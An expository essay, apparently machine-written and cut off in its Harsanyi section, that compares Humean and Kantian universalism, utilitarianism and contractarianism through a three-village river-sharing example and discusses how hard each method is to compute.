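# Universalism, Utilitarianism and Contractarianism as Ways to a Common Decision, and Why Each Is Hard to Compute

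## The problem of deciding together, and what makes a method computable

Universalism, utilitarianism and contractarianism are three accounts from moral philosophy of what justifies a shared decision among people with conflicting views. For universalists, a decision is justified if anyone could judge or will it from a standpoint open to all. For utilitarians, it is justified if it produces the greatest total welfare, and for contractarians, if the parties would agree to its terms. Philosophers have argued over the merits of these accounts since Hobbes, Hume and Kant. More recently, computer scientists have helped raise the question of whether a person or a machine could apply any of them.

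Suppose three villages, Upper, Middle and Lower, water their fields from one river and must agree on one of three plans for the dry season. An equal rota lets each village draw water for the same number of hours, a weighted rota gives Upper longer turns, and an exemption lets Upper draw freely while Middle and Lower keep to the rota. If the villages cannot agree, everyone draws freely and the river runs low. In case one, Upper then suffers as much as the others, while in case two its position at the head of the river protects it.

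| Plan | Upper | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rota | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted rota | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Exemption for Upper | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| No agreement, case one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement, case two | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers stand for how well each village fares, on a scale where a point for Upper is worth the same as a point for Lower. That is a large assumption, and not every method needs it.

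The villagers bring different viewpoints to the choice. A viewpoint is what one party believes, wants and values in the matter. Upper's farmers may think that whoever lives nearest the source has first claim, and Lower's may expect a drought that Middle's do not. To settle on one plan they need a common perspective, a standpoint from which people with different viewpoints can reach one decision. In *Moral Epistemology*, an essay on moral reasoning in public policy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel treats the search for such a standpoint as the task of morality. He writes that many theories share a first step, which is to imagine oneself in other people's place well enough to understand their preferences and interests. The theories differ on what to do with the viewpoints after that.

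A universalist examines a village's maxim, the principle on which it would be acting. A maxim states the act, the circumstances and the purpose, as in "when the others keep the rota, we will draw freely, to get a bigger harvest". The universalist tests it by universalisation, which means supposing that everyone acts on it. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), a paper on modelling moral judgement, puts the test in everyday terms: what if everyone felt at liberty to do that? The act is permissible if the imagined world goes well, and otherwise not. Because the test reveals when someone is claiming a privilege that they could not grant to everyone, a universalist will look hardest at the exemption.

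If u(x) is a village's payoff under plan x, a utilitarian holds that the right plan is the one with the largest sum of u(x) across Upper, Middle and Lower. Everyone counts equally but, as Nagel points out, only as a contributor to the total, and the method does not guarantee equal shares. Adding payoffs requires interpersonal comparison, which means measuring one person's gain against another's on a single scale. A utilitarian treats the rows for no agreement like any other outcomes, each with its own total.

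A contractarian starts with those rows because they show each village's fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. No self-interested village will sign a plan that leaves it below its fallback, so Upper bargains from a stronger position in case two than in case one. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this self-interested approach to Hobbes. It contrasts this with contractualism, which it traces to Rousseau and which starts from the equal moral status of persons. Contractualists look for terms that the parties could justify to one another as equals, and they may well give no weight to Upper's luck with geography.

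The contract idea also has an exact mathematical form. If a village values plan x at u(x) and its fallback at d, its gain from the plan is u(x) − d. The Nash bargaining solution is the plan that maximises the product of the three villages' gains. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares ways of combining what different parties value, treats this product as the contractualist counterpart of the utilitarian sum. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues describe the ideal more generally as whatever rational bargainers would agree to.

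### From a criterion to a procedure

A criterion is a statement of what makes a decision right, and a decision procedure is a method for reaching one. The villagers might accept that the right plan is the one with the greatest total welfare, and still leave the choice to a council of elders who adjust last year's rota, because the elders get closer to that total than anyone would by trying to calculate it.

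In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) draws a similar distinction between a problem and the methods for solving it, using the example of a salad bar. The problem is to find the tastiest combination of ingredients. One method is to imagine every combination and keep the best, which cannot fail but takes far too long. Another is to take everything that tastes good by itself, which is quick but may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Stenseke concedes that the distinction is harder to maintain in ethics, because someone who tells you that keeping your duties is good has already partly told you what to do.

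*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) formalizes the gap between the ideal and the feasible mathematically. Its ideal agent represents everyone affected and follows an action's consequences without end. A finite agent has to group some of those people together and stop looking ahead after a set number of steps. The paper calls the value that the finite agent can expect to lose through these shortcuts "moral regret". For instance, a planner who groups Middle and Lower together as "downstream" can only consider plans that treat the two alike, however different their needs.

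Several things can prevent a criterion from yielding a procedure, and they call for different remedies. One is a specification obstacle, where nobody has stated the method exactly enough to run it. Nagel finds this obstacle in Kant's test, which tells us to act only on principles we could will as universal laws. Working out what one "could will" takes further moral judgement at every stage. The principle of utility, by contrast, seems to Nagel to require only facts and arithmetic.

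A method may also face an information obstacle, when the facts it needs are out of reach. The table gave the payoffs, but real villagers would have to estimate them from rainfall forecasts and one another's reports, and a village has a reason to exaggerate its need for water if it gains by doing so. A complexity obstacle can remain even when the method is exact and the inputs are complete, because working out the answer takes too many steps. A faster computer may help a little with complexity, but it can't fix a vague rule or a dishonest report.

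Ethics may not be unusual in this respect. Nagel doubts that any subject has a content-free method that people could apply mechanically, and he mentions history, medicine and economics as fields without one. Philosophers disagree about whether an obstacle to the procedure also counts against the criterion.

### Counting the steps

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers count steps rather than seconds because a newer machine runs the same steps faster.

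The villages might next consider a detailed plan of 30 clauses, each of which they can accept or reject. If the clauses are independent, the villagers can take them one at a time and finish after 30 decisions. But the clauses may interact. For example, a pond at Lower may be worth digging only if Upper closes its sluice at night, and Upper may be able to tolerate closing it only if Middle lends it a tank. The villagers then have to compare whole plans. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible plans, and a council that judged one every second would need 34 years to judge them all.

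A computer that judged a billion plans a second would need only about one second, so 30 clauses are no great matter for a machine. The trouble is the growth, because every added clause doubles the number of plans. At the same speed 50 clauses take 13 days, 60 take about 37 years, and 100 take some 40 trillion years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for 60 salad ingredients at this speed, but that is the figure for one salad a second.)

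Growth by repeated doubling is exponential. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays within a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A method whose steps grow with the square takes 900 steps for 30 clauses and 3,600 for 60. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that this label is a rough guide to practice. A method whose steps grow with the thousandth power of the size is polynomial but useless, while the steps of some exponential methods grow slowly enough for the methods to be practical.

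A huge number of candidates also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The number of ways to pair applicants with jobs grows exponentially too, but in 1965 Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time method for a general version of the pairing problem, which avoids searching through every pairing. To show that a problem is hard, one needs some reason to think that no such shortcut exists.

Many problems have no known fast method. Christopher Mole's *Computational Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to assemble without a picture, though anyone can see at a glance whether a finished one is right. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered that some of these easily checked problems are universal, meaning that every other such problem translates into them. For example, a fast method for deciding whether a route can visit every station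 of any given subway network exactly once would also let us decide quickly whether three colours are enough for any given map. A problem is NP-hard if every problem whose solutions we can check quickly translates into it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. No one has a fast general method for this or any other NP-hard problem.

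Board games lead to problems that look harder still. Take Go on a board of n by n points, and ask whether Black, who moves first, can force a win from a given position. A single list of moves can't prove that Black can, because a winning strategy has to answer every possible reply by White until the end of the game. A computer can check all these possibilities with modest memory by playing out one line of moves at a time and reusing the same space for the next. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser showed in 1980 that the problem, for games with a fixed limit on the number of rounds, is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, and that it is as hard as any other problem that can be solved within such a limit on memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time.

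All of these problems could be solved given enough time. An undecidable problem could not, because no algorithm can answer every case of it, however long it runs. The standard example is the halping problem, which is to tell of any computer program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If somebody had written a perfect checker, one could write a second program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, running for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Many single cases are still easy to decide, such as a program whose only instruction is to stop.

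### What a hardness result covers

Hardness results normally concern the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes the longest. Mole explains that this is because any problem looks easy on inputs whose answers are already stored in a table, so speed on a few convenient cases reveals little about the problem. The drawback is that nobody may know how often the bad cases occur. For example, computer scientists have proved that certain questions about the video game Tetris are hard, but the proof relies on specially designed sequences of blocks, and ordinary players meet random ones. A hard problem can also become easy when some quantity stays small, as when three villages with three plans can read everything they need off a table.

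Even very large cases can sometimes be solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had established that no trip could be shorter than 855,528. The proof that Helsgaun's route was the shortest came in May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine. Researchers therefore knew almost a year before the proof that the route was within a hundredth of one per cent of the shortest possible, which would have been close enough for many purposes. For some NP-hard problems, a fast method guarantees a result within a fixed factor of the best.

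Most hardness results also depend on conjectures. The travelling salesman problem has been proved NP-hard, but this rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, largely because long efforts to find fast methods for problems of great practical value have failed. It was still unproved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review. Proofs of undecidability need no such assumption, and neither do proofs that the hardest problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time method.

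Some conjectures in this area are less secure than they seemed. Hundreds of papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's claimed method is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it does not affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Proof-checking software had accepted OpenAI's argument, but no outside specialist had validated it at the time of the announcement.

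A month later, both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this analogue as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. The proofs, if correct, fit the majority's expectation but don't settle whether P = NP. If the October refutation survives review, estimates that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis will need revising. The case against a fast method for NP-hard problems will stand, because it requires only P ≠ NP.

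## Universalism: judging from a standpoint anyone could share

David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave the idea of a standpoint open to anyone its classic forms in the eighteenth century. Hume's *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), starts from feelings and the trouble people have talking to one another when each reports only their own. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from the idea of a law that binds every rational being, regardless of its feelings.

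### Hume's general point of view

Hume thinks that moral approval comes from sympathy, by which he means our tendency to catch other people's feelings. He writes that if he were at a serious operation, the sight of the bandages and the heating irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. He thinks we approve of a trait such as generosity because it tends to do people good, and sympathy makes us pleased when they benefit.

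Hume himself raises an objection to this. We feel more sympathy for friends than for strangers, and more for our own countrymen than for foreigners, yet we approve of the same virtue equally in China and in England. If approval were only sympathy, it should weaken with distance.

He answers that we correct for our position, as we do with eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we know how it would look if we came nearer, so we don't conclude that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a man may feel more warmly towards his hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without ranking the servant's character higher, because he knows what he would feel if he were as close to Brutus.

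We need this correction because we have to talk to one another. Everyone stands in a different position, and positions change, as when a stranger becomes a friend. Hume argues that if each of us described people only from our own position, we would continually contradict one another and could not hold a reasonable conversation. We therefore judge from "some steady and general points of view".

Hume's *Conclusion* to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) finds the same shift in our vocabulary. A man who calls somebody his enemy or his rival speaks the language of self-love, and he doesn't need anyone else to feel as he does. If he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects his listeners to agree, so he has to choose a standpoint he shares with them. On the river, Lower's headman can call Upper a rival without asking Middle to share his feelings. Once he calls Upper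 greedy, he expects Middle to agree, and perhaps even Upper when calm.

Hume says that a spectator at this standpoint sets his own interests aside and sympathises with the person whose character he is judging and with those who deal with that person. Hume argues that only these interests look the same to every spectator. A traveller from another valley, judging a headman who opens his sluice at night, would consider how such a man affects his household and the farmers downstream.

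Sayre-McCord (2009), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues that this spectator isn't someone who knows everything and has no bias at all. This matters for using the method, since villagers can put themselves in a neighbour's place but can't consult an ideal observer. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, thinks that Hume's account needs more than one spectator. On his reconstruction, people have to build the general point of view together, after each has sympathised with at least some of the people affected.

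People can judge from this standpoint and still not act on their judgement. Hume admits that our passions often fail to follow our corrected judgements. A badly designed house may displease us on the owner's behalf, yet we may refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Similarly, Upper's farmers could sincerely agree that they take too much water and continue to take the same amount.

Another weakness is the appeal to language. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, points out that people can agree on the tone of a moral word while disagreeing about where it applies. We all count courage as a virtue and rashness as a vice, but that doesn't settle where courage becomes rashness. Hume draws such lines by usefulness, which is plausible, though people could share the vocabulary and draw them differently. All three villages may condemn greed and still disagree about whether Upper's longer turns are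 greedy.

Hume, too, was judging something other than plans. He thinks moral judgement concerns lasting traits of character, and that single actions matter only as signs of them. His treatment of justice comes closer to what the villages need. He observes that a single act of justice may do harm on its own, as when a court takes money from a poor man to give it to a rich one, although the whole scheme of law benefits everyone. Similarly, the villages may do better with a rota that everyone keeps than with one that each village adjusts as it sees fit, even if on some night Lower has no use for its hours while Middle's crops are wilting.

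This regard for usefulness explains why many philosophers count Hume as a forerunner of utilitarianism, and it makes his place among the universalists open to dispute. Nagel traces the utilitarian tradition to Hume's idea of general benevolence and associates universalisability with Kant alone. Hume himself pictures virtue as demanding only "just calculation, and a steady preference of the greater happiness". Millican calls the theory a "utilitarian virtue ethics", which catches both its measure of merit and its interest in character. The reason for discussing Hume here is that his argument for a common standpoint does not depend on adding up anyone's welfare. One could accept that we must judge from a shared position and then look, from that position, for something other than the largest total. (The traffic also runs the other way: the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare argued that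 universalising, if we do it consistently, leads to utilitarianism.)

### Kant's test of maxims

Kant holds that no feeling can provide the common standpoint. Feelings depend on how human beings in particular are made, but a moral law has to hold for every rational being, so he looks for its source in reason alone. Hume is just as firm that approval does not come from reason. He still gives reason a large role, as Millican emphasises, because we need it to find out what a trait leads to. But what we find out would not move us if we did not already care about the people concerned.

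The disagreement affects what one can say to a person who doesn't care. Hume's "sensible knave" hopes to seem honest while cheating whenever he would gain by it. Hume concedes that such a man may be impossible to persuade if he has no wish to see himself as virtuous. Kant claims to have an argument that applies even to the knave, because it starts from the knave's own will.

Under the Formula of Universal Law, we should act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. To apply it, a person states the maxim they are about to act on, then imagines that it has become a law of nature, so that everybody in the circumstances it names always acts on it. If they can't conceive of such a world without contradiction, the maxim contains a contradiction in conception, and they must drop it. If they can conceive of it, they ask whether they could also will it. If willing it would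 conflict with something else they will, there is a contradiction in the will, and the maxim fails.

To decide whether they "could will" something, the agent has to find out whether the imagined world is consistent, not whether they would like it. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, which attempts to put the test into formal logic, treats "would like" as a common misreading of "could will".

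Kant's best-known example is a man whose maxim is to borrow money when he is short of it and promise to repay, although he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, people would stop believing such promises and, as Kant puts it, would laugh at them as empty pretence. The maxim leads to a contradiction in conception, because the man is trying to get a loan with a promise while supposing a world in which no such promise could get him one.

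Another of Kant's examples is a man who is doing well and sees others struggling, but neither takes from them nor helps them. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this. He even thinks it might do better than it does now, when people chatter about kindness and cheat each other when they can. The man's maxim can therefore be conceived as a universal law. But he can't consistently will it as one, because he may sometimes need help himself, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it.

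Some people might reply that they would gladly manage alone. In a footnote on the rule that you should not do to others what you would not want done to you, Kant observes that many people would happily forgo help if that excused them from giving it. He takes this as a reason why the rule can't replace his own principle. But his own test may face the same difficulty, because it too appeals to the help that the man may want.

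*About the Groundwork*, a commentary on Kant's book, explains one solution. The borrower defeats a purpose he merely happens to have, getting the money, while the man who refuses to help defeats a purpose he necessarily has as a rational agent, his own well-being. A person with ordinary human needs who wills his own well-being can't reject in advance the help it may require. This improves the argument, but it relies on a modest assumption about what every rational agent must want, which logic alone doesn't establish.

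Kant connects the two contradictions with two kinds of duty. Maxims that we can't conceive as laws violate strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises. Maxims that we can conceive as laws but can't will as laws violate wide duties, such as the duty to help others. A wide duty leaves some freedom in how we fulfill it, such as whom we help and how much.

We can now test Upper's maxim, which is to draw freely when the others keep the rota. If all three villages act on it, no one keeps the rota, so the circumstance named in the maxim no longer exists and the maxim fails in conception. Upper also fails to achieve its purpose. It hoped for 15, but when everyone draws freely it gets 1 in case one and 5 in case two, and even the 5 is less than the 6 it would get from an equal rota.

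Kant writes that when we break a duty, we do not actually will that everyone should do the same. We want the rule to stand, but make an exception for ourselves. This closely fits Upper's case. Upper does not want to abolish the rota, because it keeps the river full enough to be worth drawing from.

The result depends on supposing that every village acts on the maxim, not just that every village is ready to. If all three were ready to draw freely whenever the other two kept the rota, Upper could go first. Middle and Lower would then see that Upper was no longer keeping the rota, so neither would meet the condition for drawing freely. Upper would enjoy its exemption while all three villages followed the same conditional rule. Anyone who applies the test has to exclude this weaker kind of universality, or an ordinary free-rider will pass.

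An equal rota passes the test. Every village can draw water during its own hours and then close the sluice to leave water for the others, and each gets 6. But passing shows only that a maxim is permissible, so if several plans pass, the test does not rank them.

### Whether the test is empty

G. W. F. Hegel, writing a generation after Kant, complained that the test has no content of its own. If everyone stole, for example, there would soon be no property, but a world without property is not contradictory. We find a contradiction only if we have already decided that property ought to exist, and that is the kind of thing we were supposed to learn from the test. The same complaint applies to the river, since a valley where everybody draws water as they please is conceivable, even if it is a poor place to farm.

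How well Kant can answer depends on what kind of contradiction he had in mind. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Christine Korsgaard distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable if everyone does it, as false promising would because the practice of promising would no longer exist. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with some natural purpose or with a harmonious system of purposes. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it.

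The practical reading greatly weakens Hegel's complaint. The thief wants to keep what he takes, and he couldn't keep it for long in a world where everyone stole. The premise that Hegel thought Kant had assumed without argument therefore comes from the thief's own purpose. Upper's maxim is self-defeating for the same reason, because Upper wants a harvest that depends on the other villages' restraint, even if it doesn't value the rota for its own sake.

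Violence is hard for the logical reading to handle, as Olson explains, because killing doesn't rely on any convention that would collapse if everyone did it. The practical reading can at least handle killing for money, since the killer would soon fall victim to someone else with the same idea. It does less well when the agent wants nothing that universal imitation would take away. A farmer who smashes sluices because he hates the whole valley would want everyone to join in. To condemn him, a Kantian has to appeal to the contradiction in the will, arguing that the farmer too needs water and safety, or use another of Kant's principles.

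Kant seems to have relied on such a principle himself. According to an editor's note in an English edition of the *Groundwork*, his later *Metaphysics of Morals* derives only one ethical duty, that of helping others, from anything like the Formula of Universal Law. Kant derives the other fifteen duties listed there from the principle that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Apart from the duty to help, the note says, universalisation can disqualify maxims but can't generate positive duties. Hegel was therefore wrong to think that the test excludes nothing, since it rules out false promises and free-riding, but he had better reason to doubt that it could produce a whole morality.

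Scholars also still disagree about what Kant meant. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than the practical one. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, defends a newer reading, on which the contradiction lies in simultaneously willing that the maxim be one's own and that it be a universal law. *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) defends the three older readings against Kleingeld and several others. All these readings are meant to explain why the false promise fails the test, so that case does little to decide between them. They can give different verdicts on violence, so anyone who wants to apply the test there must first choose a reading. This is a specification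 obstacle that more than two centuries of scholarship have not removed.

### Which description of the act counts

Elizabeth Anscombe raised a different objection in a 1958 paper that also proposed giving up the notion of moral obligation. Onora O'Neill, in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, calls the attack "full-blooded". Anscombe argued that Kant's rule about universal maxims is useless until somebody lays down what counts as a relevant description of an action. She thought Kant's views on lying were so rigid that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but a lie. A person hiding a fugitive might describe it as a lie told to a murderer to save a life, and a maxim of telling such lies looks much easier to universalise.

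Every action has many true descriptions. When President Truman approved the use of the atomic bomb, he put ink on paper, signed an order, and brought about the deaths of a great many innocent people. Imperial (2025) explains in *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* that an action may be good under one description and evil under another, so it seems to give us contradictory duties.

The weighted rota shows how much this can matter, because we can't tell from its payoffs why Upper should have longer turns. Here are four maxims Upper's farmers might be acting on when they open their sluice for the extra hours.

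| Upper's maxim | If it were a universal law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take longer turns than our neighbours, to get a bigger harvest | Every village has longer turns than every other | Fails in conception |
| Take longer turns if our soil dries out faster, to save the crop | Villages with dry soil have longer turns, wherever they lie | Passes, if Upper can will it when the dry soil is Middle's |
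| Take longer turns if we live nearest the source, to get a bigger harvest | The top village on every river has longer turns | Conceivable, but Upper may be unable to will it if it could find itself downstream |
| Take longer turns if we are the village called Upper on this river, to get a bigger harvest | Only Upper ever acts on it | Passes, for no good reason |

An observer on the bank would see the same people open the same sluice at the same hour in all four cases. With enough ingenuity, Upper can even defend the exemption, which clearly failed before. If Middle and Lower have consented to it, Upper can say that its maxim is to take what its neighbours freely grant, and everyone could act on that maxim.

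O'Neill's influential reply, in *Acting on Principle*, is that Kant's test applies to maxims, and an agent's maxim is the principle they really act on. A more flattering description that an advocate finds afterwards doesn't change it. We can often expose such a description by varying the facts. If Upper says that it takes longer turns because its soil is dry, we can ask whether it would give them up if Middle had the dry soil instead. If it would not, the soil was never part of its maxim. O'Neill has also argued that the problem arises mainly for spectators, who must decide how to describe something already done. A person who is still deliberating has no act to describe yet, only a principle to adopt or reject.

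This works well against excuses but less well against self-deception. Kant doubted that we can ever be certain of our motives, since a hidden fear of disgrace may always lie behind an honest promise. A sincere maxim may also leave out what matters most. Farmers who have never thought about Lower's fields will not mention them, and if the agent's own description determines what is relevant, nobody can object that it is incomplete.

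A joint decision makes things worse, because the parties may support the same plan for different reasons, leaving no single maxim behind it. Upper may support the weighted rota because of its soil, Middle because it is tired of quarrelling, and one of Lower's elders because somebody has paid him. Anscombe mocked Kant's idea of legislating for oneself by comparing it to calling each private decision a vote, which the voter always wins by one to nil. Her objection has some force here, since three parties each legislate for themselves but have to share one river.

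Korsgaard's practical reading helps somewhat, because it focuses on the purpose of the act. A village's name does nothing to make crops grow, so we have a reason to remove it from the maxim. But living nearest the source helps explain how Upper can get a bigger harvest, so that detail stays in and the disputed case remains unsettled.

A more drastic remedy is to keep circumstances out of maxims and allow only an action and a purpose. Olson does this for now in his formal version, and he cites Barbara Herman on the danger that people will tailor their maxims to get the verdict they want. But this removes good reasons as well as bad ones. A village that needs extra water because its soil is dry would have the same maxim as any other village that takes extra water to save its crop.

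Herman's own solution takes the opposite approach. She argues that before we apply Kant's test, our upbringing has already taught us what she calls rules of moral salience. These rules pick out the features of a situation that call for justification, such as that an act deceives somebody or takes what another person depends on. Someone who has learned them will not describe opening a sluice without mentioning the villages below it. Of the replies, this is the most believable as an account of how decent people reason, and it explains why no one would seriously propose the maxim about the village called Upper.

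Accepting it also means conceding a good deal to Anscombe. If the rules of salience have to be in place before the test begins, then much of the moral judgment has been made before anyone universalises anything, and a person who lacked those rules could not make up for it by applying the formula more carefully. The parties to a dispute may also have learned different rules. Upper's farmers may have grown up believing that they have first claim to the water, and Lower's farmers that a river belongs to everyone along it. The two villages can then each apply the test correctly to their own description of the weighted rota and get different results. They will at least have learned that they disagree about whether position counts, but they will need something besides the test to settle it.

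## Utilitarianism: adding up everyone's welfare

Utilitarians would settle the dispute about position by comparing everyone's total welfare under each plan. They would care that Upper is nearest the source only if this affects somebody's welfare. In the table of payoffs, the equal rota and the weighted rota each total 18 and the exemption totals 21, so for utilitarians the exemption is the right plan. Failing to agree is much worse, with a total of 3 in case one and 7 in case two.

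John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), saw a great advantage in having a single standard like this. He argued that if several moral rules each have independent authority, there is no "common umpire" to decide between them when they conflict. Upper's rule about first claims and Lower's rule about shared rivers conflict in this way, but a utilitarian can at least tell both villages what to investigate.

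### Bentham's calculation

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who made the doctrine widely known, explained how to find the total in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, we also need to know the fecundity of the pleasures and pains it causes, which is the chance that they will lead to more of the same kind, and their purity, which is the chance that they will not lead to the opposite kind. The seventh and last factor is extent, the number of people the act affects.

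Suppose a legislator wants to assess the exemption. He starts with one of the people it affects most directly, say a farmer in Lower, and values each pleasure and pain that it first causes her, such as relief that the quarrelling is over and worry about her dry field. He then values the later ones, such as the burden of a loan she takes out after a poor harvest. The balance of all her pleasures against all her pains shows whether the exemption is good or bad for her. He does the same for everyone else it affects, then adds up the balances separately for those who gain and those who lose, and compares the two sums.

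Bentham is precise about the order of these steps, but he doesn't explain in this chapter how to turn the circumstances into a number. He doesn't say, for example, whether a pain that is twice as intense and half as long has the same value. He defends the method by pointing out that people already value land in much this way, since they pay more if they will hold it for longer, are surer of getting it or will get it sooner. He admits that nobody considers intensity when valuing land, because it depends on how each owner will use the land. This exception is awkward because a buyer can look up the length of a lease but not how much anyone will enjoy the land. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, nevertheless adopted Bentham's first four circumstances as his basis for treating pleasure and pain as quantities.

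Bentham offered the full calculation mainly as a standard for judging simpler methods. He did not expect people to carry it out before every moral judgement, or even before every law or court ruling. But he wanted them to keep it in view, and thought their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full calculation.

### Mill's changes

Mill accepted that happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, but he thought the kind of pleasure matters as well as the amount. To compare two pleasures, he relied on the judgment of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, without feeling morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even though it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. Mill expected such judges to prefer the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination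 and the moral feelings. He concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

One objection is that many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Mill replies that some of them give in to temptation while knowing better, and that others have lost their capacity for higher pleasures through lack of use and so no longer count as judges. This may often be true, but it makes the test hard for Mill's view to fail, since he can disqualify anyone who chooses the lower pleasure by citing that choice as evidence.

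Mill's change also affects the arithmetic. Suppose Upper would spend its extra harvest on feasts, while Lower would have to take its children out of school to carry water. Bentham could in principle find some number of feasts that outweighs the schooling. If Mill's judges would not exchange the schooling for any number of feasts, no such number exists, and we can't add both on one ordinary scale. Mill defends relying on these judges by arguing that we have no better authority on quantity either. Only people who have felt two pains can tell us which is more acute, so he thinks we should trust the same people about quality, or the majority of them if they disagree.

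His other change concerns how we use the standard from day to day. Critics had complained that there is no time before acting to work out an action's effects on general happiness. Mill answers that there has been plenty of time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species". People have learned from experience that murder and theft make others miserable, so no one tempted to commit them has to work this out again. Mill calls the rules drawn from this experience secondary principles. He compares them to the Nautical Almanack, the book of astronomical tables that sailors used to find their position. Navigation is founded on astronomy, but sailors went to sea with the calculations already done.

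Mill therefore says that we should consult the principle of utility directly only when secondary principles conflict. Middle's farmers can usually keep the rota without thinking about total welfare. But if Lower's barns catch fire during Middle's hours, the rule about keeping to one's turn conflicts with the one about helping neighbours, and Middle's farmers have to ask which matters more to everyone's happiness.

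The comparison with the almanac works well as a reply to the complaint about time. It is less reassuring about where the tables came from. Astronomers calculated the positions of the stars and could check them every clear night, whereas nobody calculated most of our moral rules, and some of them may have survived because they suited powerful people. Upper's farmers inherited their belief in a first claim to the water just as they inherited their belief that stealing is wrong. Mill doesn't deny this. He insists that the accepted moral code has no divine authority, that mankind still has much to learn about the effects of actions, and that philosophers could easily improve many of the rules. But to improve a rule, someone has to work out what it does to people's welfare, so the calculation has to take place somewhere. (How much work it takes to predict and compare the outcomes is a separate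 difficulty.)

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Neither Bentham nor Mill gave much of a reason for adding up everyone's welfare. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham offers none. Mill says little more than that each person's happiness is good for that person, and infers that the happiness of all is good for all of them taken together. Someone could agree with this and still want to give extra weight to people who are badly off.

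The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for utilitarianism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He considered choices between prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, requires a person's ranking of prospects to satisfy four conditions. First, the person can compare any two prospects. Second, the ranking never runs in a circle. Third, mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two is better. Fourth, if one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is better than it and some gamble on them is worse.

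If a person's preferences satisfy these conditions, we can assign each outcome a utility so that the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. We find these utilities by looking at preferences over gambles. Suppose that in case one Lower likes the equal rota best and no agreement least, and we give these utilities of 1 and 0. If Lower finds the weighted rota exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the equal rota and a 40 per cent chance of no agreement, the weighted rota has a utility of 0.6. This matches the table, where 4 lies 60 per cent of the way from 1 to 6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying all of Lower's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent.

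Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person i ranks prospects in accordance with expected utility theory, with utilities uᵢ.
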